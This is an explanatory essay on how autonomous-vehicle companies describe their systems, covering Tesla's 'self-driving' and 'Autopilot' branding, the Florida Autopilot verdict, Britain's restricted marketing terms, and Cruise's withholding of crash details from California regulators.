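Tesla is in a difficult position because it seems to agree with its critics about what "self-driving" means. *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* (Smith, 2025) documents a broad consensus among developers and regulators, including Tesla, that the term correctly applies only to a system whose user need not pay attention.

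Buyers have had less success than the regulator. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Californians could not sue Tesla as a group over its claim that cars built since 2016 had the hardware for full self-driving. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) explains that the judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen. They did not decide whether Tesla's claim was true. A regulator is better placed than customers to police product names because it can act against a misleading statement without tracing who read it.

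### The Florida verdict

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and crashed, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a death in a case involving Autopilot, and ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by defence lawyers, calls the verdict the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

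The plaintiffs' lawyer told the jury that Tesla's choice of the word "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Before the trial, the judge's opinion had also mentioned a 2016 Tesla video, which said that the person in the driver's seat was there "for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage.

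The verdict does not establish whether, or how much, the name contributed to the crash, because jurors could weigh the marketing together with the car's design and warnings. Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and the jury put most of the responsibility on him. California's DMV, by contrast, ruled on the wording itself, which did not require a crash.

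According to Insurance Journal (2026), the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending that summer. Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to ifeng Tech (2026). If compensation is taken as $43 million, that limit would be about $129 million.

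### Britain's list of restricted words

Great Britain has chosen to regulate the words before a case arises. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, only cars that the government has authorised as self-driving may be marketed with certain terms. Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) gives 7 January 2027 as the date when the restriction takes effect. Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* lists the eight terms:

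- automated
- automated driving
- autonomous
- autonomous driving
- drive autonomously
- drive itself
- driverless
- self-driving

A second offence covers marketing that could confuse people about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself, whatever words it uses. "Robotaxi" and "AI driver" fall under this offence. "Autopilot" presumably does too. It is not on the list, although Moss and colleagues recommended considering it. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a business that only passes on someone else's advertisement has a defence if it had no reason to suspect a problem.

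The UK government gave two reasons for the offences. Misleading marketing can persuade drivers that they needn't watch the road, and it can undermine trust in companies whose cars do drive themselves. The list should help with the first problem fairly soon. The second will take longer because people don't yet understand the protected words well. In the survey, 51 per cent either didn't know how much attention "an autonomous car" requires or answered incorrectly. Reserving a word for authorised cars will make its use more accurate, but somebody still has to teach the public what it means.

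By October 2026, Tesla's European websites called the system "Tesla Assisted Driving", while its US site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). When Dutch regulators approved a more restricted version in April, they said a car with the system "is not self-driving". Tesla can evidently sell the product under a plainer name when a regulator's approval depends on it.

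### What Cruise did not tell regulators

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path. The car misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over for safety, dragging her along and making her injuries worse.

Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. The DMV later complained that it had seen video only up to the first stop and had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to show the full video but a poor internet connection had probably interrupted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The company also gave journalists an account that left out the dragging.

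On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The state's utilities commission also suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its workforce in December.

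Cruise agreed to pay small fines of $112,500 to the utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and accepted a further $500,000 fine. In December 2024 General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into the business, stopped funding the robotaxi service, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition.

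The evidence doesn't clearly show that the cover-up, rather than the crash, destroyed Cruise. The DMV was also dealing with a real safety problem, and might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described the dragging in its first phone call. General Motors also had commercial reasons to leave the robotaxi business.

Cruise's concealment probably damaged trust in the company more than the collision itself did. A human driver started the crash, and Cruise could have fixed its software's response, as it tried to do by recalling 950 cars that November. But a software update was no longer enough once regulators doubted Cruise's reports. Regulators depend on companies for mileage, video and crash descriptions, so leaving out the worst part of one crash casts doubt on everything else a company has sent them. Cruise's earlier claims to be safer than human drivers became harder to believe,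 even if the figures behind them were right.

### Does one company's failure hurt the others?

People in the industry often argue that one company's bad crash sets everyone back. Some evidence from Britain supports this. Moss and colleagues asked people there who believed that self-driving cars were on sale to name a brand, and about half named Tesla, whose cars in Britain were not self-driving. If people associate the whole technology with Tesla, news of an Autopilot crash can easily reduce their trust in Waymo too. In 2021 Waymo said it would stop using "self-driving" and call its technology "fully autonomous" instead, to separate itself from makers of driver assistance. Unfortunately, the British public finds "autonomous" a harder word than "self-driving".

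AAA's surveys show no national rise in fear of self-driving vehicles after the Cruise crash. In early 2023, before the crash, 68 per cent of US drivers were afraid of them, compared with 66 per cent in early 2024, a few months after it. Fear might otherwise have fallen further, and a national average could hide a local reaction in San Francisco, but a large, lasting national increase should have been visible.

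Regulators and passengers distinguished between Cruise and Waymo. California suspended Cruise but let Waymo continue, and Waymo's taxi business in the state kept growing. Waymo's passengers had chosen to ride, so their behaviour is not evidence about people who stayed away.

Cruise harmed its competitors more clearly through regulation. California's 2026 rules, which let the DMV shrink a fleet or bring back safety drivers, apply to every company, not just one that has misled officials. Careful operators have to do some of the work that Cruise made necessary. They may also benefit, because an honest safety record is worth more when outsiders can check it.

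Riders and regulators who deal with a named service seem to tell companies apart. The much larger number of people who have never seen a robotaxi and know the technology only through headlines seem less likely to do so.

### What a clear claim would state

A company could avoid much of this confusion by saying who supervises its cars, where they drive, how far they have driven and how often they have crashed. An invented example might read:

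> From January to June, our taxis drove two million miles on city streets in Austin. No employee was in the cars, and no one was assigned to watch them remotely and step in. The taxis were in four crashes that injured someone, counting all crashes regardless of who was at fault.

At Waymo's estimated crash rate for Austin, human drivers would have about 6.5 injury crashes over that distance, so the claim is encouraging. But with only four crashes, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 4.6 per million miles, above the human rate of 3.25, so luck could explain the good result. The claim also doesn't cover freeways or any other city.

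Each part prevents a specific misunderstanding. Without the sentence about supervision, a reader could not tell whether an employee had prevented other crashes. "Whoever was at fault" keeps the company from leaving out crashes it blames on others. "Injured someone" is easier to check than Tesla's "notable incidents". If monitors had ridden in some of the cars, the company would need to report those miles and crashes separately.

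The same approach works for privately owned cars. Telling buyers that "you must watch the road the whole time, and the car may not warn you before it makes a mistake" answers the question that 44 per cent of the British sample got wrong.
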